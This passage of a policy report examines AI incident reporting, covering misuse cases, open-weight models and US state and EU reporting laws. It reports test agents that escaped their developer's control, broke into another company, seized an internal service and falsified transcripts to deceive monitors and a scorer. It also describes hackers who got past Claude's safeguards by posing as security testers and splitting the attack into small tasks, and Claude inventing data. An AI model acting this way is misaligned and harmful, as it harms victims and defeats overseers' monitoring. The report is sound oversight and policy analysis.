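Storage periods may be too short for this. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The false tip to Philadelphia's police, which came from Anthropic's own testing, took about ten weeks to surface. If a customer's agent had sent it under the 30-day rule, the logs would have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents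 are more likely or could be more severe, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money. They acknowledge that this would require more storage and reduce privacy.

### What the guidance offers victims

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

The agencies wrote for the organisation that runs the agent. The victim usually starts out knowing much less, as Hugging Face did, and can't contact the agent's operator without first identifying it. A readiness checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, includes the questions a firm faces when a supplier's internal test breaks into its systems: whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers.

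Under the guidance, AI companies should coordinate with affected parties and open a channel through which outsiders can report a suspected control incident. Such a channel might have saved Hugging Face time in July, but it would not have helped Services Australia, which had not noticed the agent in its Medicare portal.

NIST's planned work may close some of the gap. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people, lists future tasks that include updating the general guide to incident response and dividing duties more clearly between developers, deployers and users. But even with a perfect guide, victims would still depend on the AI company for the logs, and voluntary guidance can't oblige the company to hand them over.

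## Misuse by attackers, and models that nobody monitors

When an attacker misuses a model, the developer may have no logs to hand over. The criminal in event C uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can keep a record of every phishing message the model wrote. If the criminal had downloaded a free model and run it on a laptop, the developer would have no record, and the grid company might never suspect that AI was involved.

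### A campaign the developer could see

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

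Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, so this was a misuse incident rather than a control incident.

The percentage also leaves out the software that the hackers built to direct Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the operation (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

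The hackers hid their purpose by telling Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and that Claude was carrying out several operations a second at the peak. Only a company that could see all the requests together could have noticed the pattern.

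Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after detection. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long it went undetected.

Security researchers complained that they could do little with what Anthropic published. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, and a consultant quoted by The Stack both pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Organisations without such an agreement, such as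 a small manufacturer, still had no indicators to search for.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic had partly answered this by admitting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work, but it did not publish how often this happened. SC Media, a security trade publication, added that statements from victims, confirmation by a government and more detail on the detection method would have strengthened Anthropic's claims.

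Because of these gaps, outsiders have to trust Anthropic for the figure of 80 to 90%, and the company has a commercial interest in showing both that its model is powerful and that the company watches for abuse. The gaps do not suggest that Anthropic invented the campaign. CyberScoop misreported the number of victims, saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had counted about 30 targets and only a handful of successful break-ins. A database editor who relied on that article would have recorded several times too many victims.

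### Models that leave no logs with the developer

Anthropic could investigate because every request to Claude passed through systems it could monitor, under accounts it could ban. But anyone who downloads the published weights of an open-weight model can run it without any connection to its developer. The developer doesn't see the requests or know who is making them, and it can't withdraw the downloaded copy. A legal duty on developers to report misuse of these models would therefore achieve little.

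Models that nobody monitors could matter for serious attacks. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which tested a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. An open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor directed the worm. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to 20.4 machines on average. The worm ran on the computers it had taken over, so no AI company could have detected it from its own logs or stopped it by closing an account.

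The test favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall, so the results don't show how far such a worm would get in a well-defended company. The worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, and the researchers had deliberately given it no means of hiding. A company that monitored its network would have had a fair chance of noticing it, but whatever the company's defences, nobody else would have seen the attack.

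Event B, the theft of a frontier model's weights, could leave a more capable model similarly unmonitored. The developer can watch for misuse while the model stays on its servers. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere can use it as privately as any open-weight model, and the developer may be unable to link later attacks to the theft.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the largest theft of 2026. Binance held most of the evidence and published an incident report five days later. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report's timeline.

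In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, persuaded him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems, and nine days later they began emptying the wallets.

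Ori Segal, the head of a security company, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack's only new element was the use of the victim's AI, and that none of the other steps needed a model.

The event is hard to classify. If the AI tool only did what any logged-in employee could have asked it to do, this was a misuse incident involving the victim's own tool. If the hackers tampered with the tool or bypassed its restrictions, they also damaged its integrity, and the event would belong in the taxonomy of Bieringer and colleagues, which excludes attacks that only use AI as a tool.

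If Binance's tool used an outside AI company's model, that company would have struggled to see anything wrong, because the hackers' requests would have come from a legitimate customer's account. Binance was better placed to notice unusual use of the tool from an employee's computer.

The exchange also had little choice about going public, because it couldn't hide a $6.3 billion loss. A smaller firm wouldn't face that pressure if its internal assistant had helped an intruder read some confidential files.

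### Was AI involved, and whose?

Some commentators decided that AI had played an important part in the Binance theft before Binance explained what had happened. On 30 October, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a warning that the theft was the start of a wave of AI hacking. Three days later, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported that security experts believed North Korean hackers were using AI to research targets and deceive people. The FBI had blamed a North Korean group for the theft, but North Korea denied the accusation.

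Landymore (2026) reported in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when he clicked on a malicious advertisement. He got a tampered version of Homebrew, an ordinary tool for installing software. Landymore also wondered whether the hackers had used AI to make the personal photos and videos that won the second engineer's trust, but Binance's report left that unclear.

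Binance's investigators reported finding only one AI element, the use of the company's internal tool. Segal may well be right that the other steps needed no model, but the hackers may still have used one, since people often use AI for work they could do without it.

An attack usually leaves much more evidence of what the attacker did than of whether AI helped. A fluent phishing message might come from a language model or from a person who writes well, and a malicious script does the same damage whoever wrote it. Speed is a somewhat better clue, since people can't type several commands a second, but conventional software is fast too. According to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), the thieves moved the stolen money through thousands of "seemingly automated" transactions, which a simple script could have made.

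The victim of an attack may be unable to identify the model used, even when AI is plainly involved. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken into its servers in July, but OpenAI had matching records from its test. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, nobody else has such records, and investigators may be able to identify the model only if they obtain the attacker's computer.

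Identifying the attacker is a separate problem. Although Anthropic had the hackers' requests to Claude, it relied partly on indirect evidence to link them to China. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and the choice of targets. He also noted that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He had other evidence he could not disclose.

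Public databases have to classify events without most of this information. The OECD monitor's April entry *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) combines thefts totaling more than $600 million. The monitor's stated reason for the classification is that the underlying article mentions AI in the attacks. Anyone using this entry to add up losses from AI-enabled crime would therefore count the full amount, whether the thieves depended on AI or only used it to edit a few emails.

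### Reporting beyond frontier developers

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their policy memo responding to New York's new law on frontier developers. The law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that these criteria capture too little of the danger from AI agents, which also depends on how much an agent does by itself, where people use it and what tools it has. One of their main examples is the Toronto worm, in which a small model became dangerous once it could act on a network.

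They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the organisations that deploy models, because developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents. They also want common standards for incident reports and follow-up analysis, less burdensome ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They think New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Another concern is that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

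Their case for a wider reporting system is strong when an honest company uses an open-weight model and something goes wrong, because the company can see what happened when the developer can't. The case is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads and runs a model won't report the attack. Someone else has to notice it, and each possible witness sees only part of it.

| Possible reporter | What it may observe | Why it may stay silent |
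|---|---|---|
| Company that deploys a model in its own product or internal tool | Its users' requests and the tool's actions | The report may reveal poor security |
| Victim | Damage, malicious files and network records | Fear of lawsuits or embarrassment, or no sign that AI was involved |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers, and how heavily they use them | Promises of confidentiality to customers |
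| Outside researcher | Weaknesses found by testing a model | Fear of legal action or of losing access |
| Whistleblower | Incidents that an employer has kept quiet | Fear of dismissal or a lawsuit |

Cloud hosts could help when an attacker rents computers to run an open-weight model. But a model uses the processors in much the same way whether it is writing phishing messages or homework, so a host would normally need a tip or access to the content to detect misuse. Inspecting every customer's content would intrude on all of them to catch a few criminals. It would also miss the Toronto worm, unless the worm infected the host's own machines.

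Victims see the harm directly, but individual employees may hide what they know. Segal points out that an engineer who downloads malicious software during a job interview has to admit to looking for another job before anyone can investigate. He has no evidence that this delayed Binance's response. He suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. This would require little of employers, although some employees might reasonably doubt that a manager would disregard the job search.

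The most detailed proposals concern reports from outside researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and 33 colleagues (2025), calls for AI companies to run programmes for disclosing flaws, modelled on the bug bounties through which software companies pay people to report security weaknesses. The programmes would accept a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise that protects researchers from legal action for their work. The paper also calls for shared infrastructure for passing each report to everyone the flaw might affect. A way around one company's safeguards often works on another company's model, so telling only the first company leaves the others exposed.

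These programmes would mostly produce reports of vulnerabilities rather than misuse incidents. A researcher can show that a model will write convincing phishing messages aimed at a power station's staff, but usually can't see whether a criminal has asked it to. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't replace the copies people already have.

Whistleblowers can report misuse that a company detected but told nobody about. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that most of the frontier AI frameworks it compared protect whistleblowers, though New York's law does not. These protections don't help when attackers use a model that no company monitors, because no employee is in a position to see the misuse.

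### Why more reports may not mean more attacks

Because so few people can see misuse, the number of reports depends heavily on how hard those people look. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and malware research, gives Anthropic's November 2025 report one threat-actor label and its September 2026 misuse report 37. The first report covers a single campaign and the second covers many cases, so the figures don't show a 37-fold increase. Anthropic had also expanded its detection after the 2025 campaign, which would have raised the number of cases it found even if attackers had done nothing new.

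Better detection can also push attackers to open-weight models, so the number of reports can fall even as attacks rise. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with AI in one year, 50 of them through models on developers' servers. If the developers detect and report 40% of those 50, they file 20 reports. The next year there are 120 attacks, but only 30 use the developers' servers because most criminals have moved to open-weight models. The developers now detect and report 60% of those 30, so they file 18 reports.

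Some attackers may already choose models to avoid being monitored. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted to stay hidden would probably have built its own system instead of using Claude. She inferred that the hackers wanted attention, but they may have just found Claude better at the job. Either way, developers' reports are a poor sample of AI-assisted attacks because they leave out attackers who ran a model privately to stay hidden.

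Reports would be easier to interpret if developers also published how they found each case, how much of their traffic they screened and when they changed their methods. Readers could then at least tell whether a rise in reported cases followed a new detection system. Nobody can supply this information for open-weight models, so the best available evidence would be victims' reports that separate what investigators confirmed about the use of AI from what they suspect.

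## The California, New York and Illinois laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers report their most serious incidents to the state. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California officials said the break-in did not have to be reported. Two of the law's four reporting categories apply only after someone has died or suffered bodily injury, and a third applies only after a catastrophe has caused harm.

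### Who has to report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first law in the country on the safety of frontier AI. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

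SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the fine for not reporting applies only to large ones. A start-up that trained a big enough model with investors' money would have to report an incident but would face no penalty under SB 53 if it didn't.

Nobody else has a duty to report. This exempts companies that build a frontier model into their own products and outside testers such as Irregular or the UK AI Security Institute, even when they run the model themselves. Members of the public may send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which collects them. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

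New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in both states. New York also uses a revenue threshold of $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor might find an incident that a company had failed to report. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, so any fault in California's wording could spread to other states.

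### The four categories

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Category | Key words | Must someone die or suffer bodily injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, tampering with or theft of model weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, if property damage exceeds $1 billion |
| Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
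| Deception of the developer | "deceptive techniques", "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause a disaster: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
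- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Property damage counts only if it is catastrophic in scale, though news reports sometimes make the law sound broader. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that companies generally have to report when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to "injuries or damages".

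SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of model weights if it causes any property damage or loss. But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and does not require companies to report anything.

### Deadlines, fines and secrecy

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

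SB 53's 24-hour rule has a gap because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once someone has died or been injured. If an agent had escaped its developer's control and was about to switch off a hospital's ventilators, the rule would not apply unless the agent had also deceived the developer badly enough to meet the deception test. Without such deception, SB 53 would not require the developer to call the hospital, although a sensible company would do so anyway.

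The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. California could therefore receive a prompt report of a fatal incident but never the root cause analysis.

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

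The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive redacted versions.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said that fines for later violations could reach $3 million and that a new office within the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers.

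SB 53 can also make federal guidance binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are about as strict as California's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document instead of California's standards violates California law if it doesn't comply. The federal guidance of October 2026 might qualify, but it covers near misses, so a company would have little reason to take on the wider duty.

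### The Hugging Face intrusion

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these events triggered the law.

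The wording of three of the four categories makes this conclusion hard to dispute. The agents took data and code from Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have stolen or altered the weights of a frontier model. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but no one died or suffered bodily injury. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the catastrophic-risk list, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

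The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the disaster, so a much smaller harm is hard to describe as that risk coming true. A lawyer could argue that the risk "materialized" when the agents attacked, so that any harm from the attack counts, but this seems strained.

The deception category is a closer call. It has three conditions, and there is a reasonable argument that the agents met each of them.

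The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which are among the main records a developer uses to monitor agents. The agents' deception was also aimed at the automated scorer, but a scorer measures performance, so deceiving it looks more like cheating in an exam than evading monitoring.

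The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". On the more natural reading, this exception doesn't apply, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Officials could, however, have decided that misconduct during a hacking test was to be expected.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the argument is probably weakest here. About 700 agents attacked a real company together, which suggests that they could do much more harm to a power grid or a bank. An official could reply that the agents only stole some data to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than 50 deaths.

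SB 53 requires courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and one stated purpose is to keep the authorities informed of emerging risks. This favours the broader reading, so the officials could have reached a different answer, although theirs was also reasonable on the facts available in the summer. Constantin's article appeared on 24 August, two days before METR published what it had found in the transcripts. No court has decided the question, and courts in New York and Illinois would not have to follow California's officials.

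Even if the intrusion had qualified, neither California's nor New York's deadline would have required OpenAI to report it before telling the public. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due in New York on 23 July and in California by 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement.

The deadline would have been more useful for the near miss on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, but with a 72-hour deadline it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents began doing most of their damage at Hugging Face. Officials might not have understood the report in time or known what to do with it, but they at least could have asked OpenAI why it had resumed testing. The reporting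 threshold would have to cover near misses for the deadline to apply.

Below California's threshold, a US developer often has no other duty to disclose. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that every state requires companies to give notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, and that publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Alarming behaviour in a test may not trigger either duty.

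### The five test events in California

None of the test events clearly has to be reported under SB 53.

| Event | Reportable? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned model harms a patient | No, because a model that only reads scans is not a frontier model | The attacker poisons a frontier model, if this counts as unauthorised modification of its weights |
| B: stolen model weights | Not yet | Someone dies or suffers an injury as a result |
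| C: phishing of grid staff | No | Very little, while a person directs the attack |
| D: agent enters another firm's servers | Probably not | The agent deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe |
| E: hiring model rejects women | No | Nothing, since discrimination is not in any category |

Event B, the theft of a frontier model, is the most troubling result. The theft could give a hostile state a dangerous tool, yet the developer could legally keep it from the Office of Emergency Services as long as nobody was hurt. Even if someone later died, the duty to report might not arise, because the developer might be unable to link the death to the theft. An employee who disclosed the theft would have legal protection only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the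 company had broken the law.

Event C exposes a different gap. Suppose the criminal succeeds, the grid fails and 100 people die. The harm is large enough, but the law's definition also depends on what the model did. The model did not help with one of the listed kinds of weapon or escape anyone's control, and the criminal supervised the attack. On a literal reading, the blackout might not be a critical safety incident, even though a frontier model helped cause it. The law would be more likely to cover the same blackout if the criminal had left the model to work unsupervised.

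New York's shorter deadline would not by itself change any of these results, because it applies only to events that meet the law's definition. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gaps as California's wherever they use its definition.

### How high the threshold should be

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that narrowing the law had been a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53 as well.

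SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if no one was injured. Reportable incidents included a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents plainly acted by themselves, though OpenAI could have disputed that they demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. The bill would have been much more likely to cover event B, because it also listed the theft of model weights.

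There are good reasons to set a high threshold. A small state office can give each report proper attention if it receives only a few serious ones. If companies had reported every escape from a test environment in the summer of 2026, the one report that mattered could have gone unread for weeks. A company that must report every small lapse may also stop looking for them.

A high reporting threshold suits a law meant to punish or to respond to emergencies, but SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues describe it as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose bad rules if they act early and may leave people in danger if they wait. A definition that mostly requires harm produces very little evidence because it leaves out most near misses, which are probably far more common. California could keep the volume of reports manageable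 by asking for a one-line entry on each near miss and a full report only on the worst.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat sorting incoming reports as a problem the state has to solve early. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which may have to file them.

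*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more favorable to the approach of the three state laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against telling companies how to build a model safely, but a weaker one against a broader reporting duty, which only requires companies to describe what has already happened.

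Advocates of stricter rules also doubt whether California can enforce its existing reporting duty. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. In 2026 California passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a framework for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Auditors could help, but only if they also examine events that companies chose not to report.

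On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past "a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

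Monitoring would address the longest delay in the 2026 cases, the time before the companies noticed anything. But OpenAI's description of a serious incident fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better than the other events. It would leave out the visa applications and the false tip to the police. It would also leave out the takeover on 5 July, because the service belonged to OpenAI. Better monitoring would not bring more events to the state's attention unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident.

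The request may also have served OpenAI's interests. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors may be unable to afford such safeguards. OpenAI wrote that its new controls had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. California could largely spare smaller developers this burden by limiting the monitoring duty to large frontier developers, as it already does with fines.

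### Reports so far and proposed changes

California does not appear to have published how many critical safety incidents developers have reported. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If officials apply the threshold as they did in the Hugging Face case, the first report may list very few incidents or none, which could mislead readers because agents broke into several organisations in 2026.

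SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend updates. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

In September 2026, Newsom separately ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend companies' reporting requirements to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The recommendations, released on 18 November, call for expanded incident reporting, independent safety testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

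Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for them. He did not name the lawmakers, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney have announced AI safety proposals, Becker's on the pace of AI development and McNerney's on safety standards and evaluations. As Wolffe describes them, neither changes the definition of a critical safety incident. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, but has not said whether that would include events in which nobody gets hurt.

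## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes two duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under Article 55, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

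### Two duties

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk AI system on the EU market | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | Usually the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and national authorities where appropriate |
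| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | "Without undue delay" |
| Position in December 2026 | Postponed in practice | Applies |

A provider is the company that develops a system or model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. When an employer buys a hiring tool, the provider is the company that made the tool, not the employer, so that company has the duty to report under Article 73.

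The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

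The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Article 73 also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, but it covers no systems yet because a 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess their effect on fundamental rights, a duty that now starts on 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

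### What makes an incident serious

Both duties rely on the definition in Article 3(49), which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
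- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list closely matches the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, except on rights. The OECD requires a serious violation, whereas under the Act any breach of the relevant obligations is enough. A single unlawful rejection by a hiring model could therefore count, while minor damage to a car would not. Near misses never count, because the harm must have happened.

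The word "indirectly" covers cases where a system contributes to harm through a person's actions. If a model labels a diseased scan as healthy and a radiologist relies on the label, the model has indirectly led to the patient's late treatment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a provider hears about a serious injury on 1 March and by 4 March thinks its system probably caused it, it must report then rather than wait until 16 March. After a death, suspicion of a link is enough to require a report, and the limit is ten days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread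 infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects evidence that an engineer might otherwise destroy by fixing the fault. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission.

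Companies had little help with these terms in 2025. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August of that year, but the draft did not come out until 26 September. The draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not define "undue delay." The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a way to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Code's ninth commitment, on serious incidents, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm.

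| Result of the incident | Limit under Article 73 | Limit for a first report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

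The five-day category matters most for AI security, and it has no equivalent in Article 3(49). It covers a break-in or a theft of weights without requiring proof that anyone was hurt, but the breach must be serious. As in Article 73, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report.

A first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and what the provider has done about it. The provider updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a root cause analysis among the required contents, but the provider can leave that for a later report. Later reports should also cover related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, so near misses can reach the AI Office only as background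 to a serious incident.

This schedule would have suited the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so the first report would have been due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. In California, by contrast, a developer can send one short statement with no later update.

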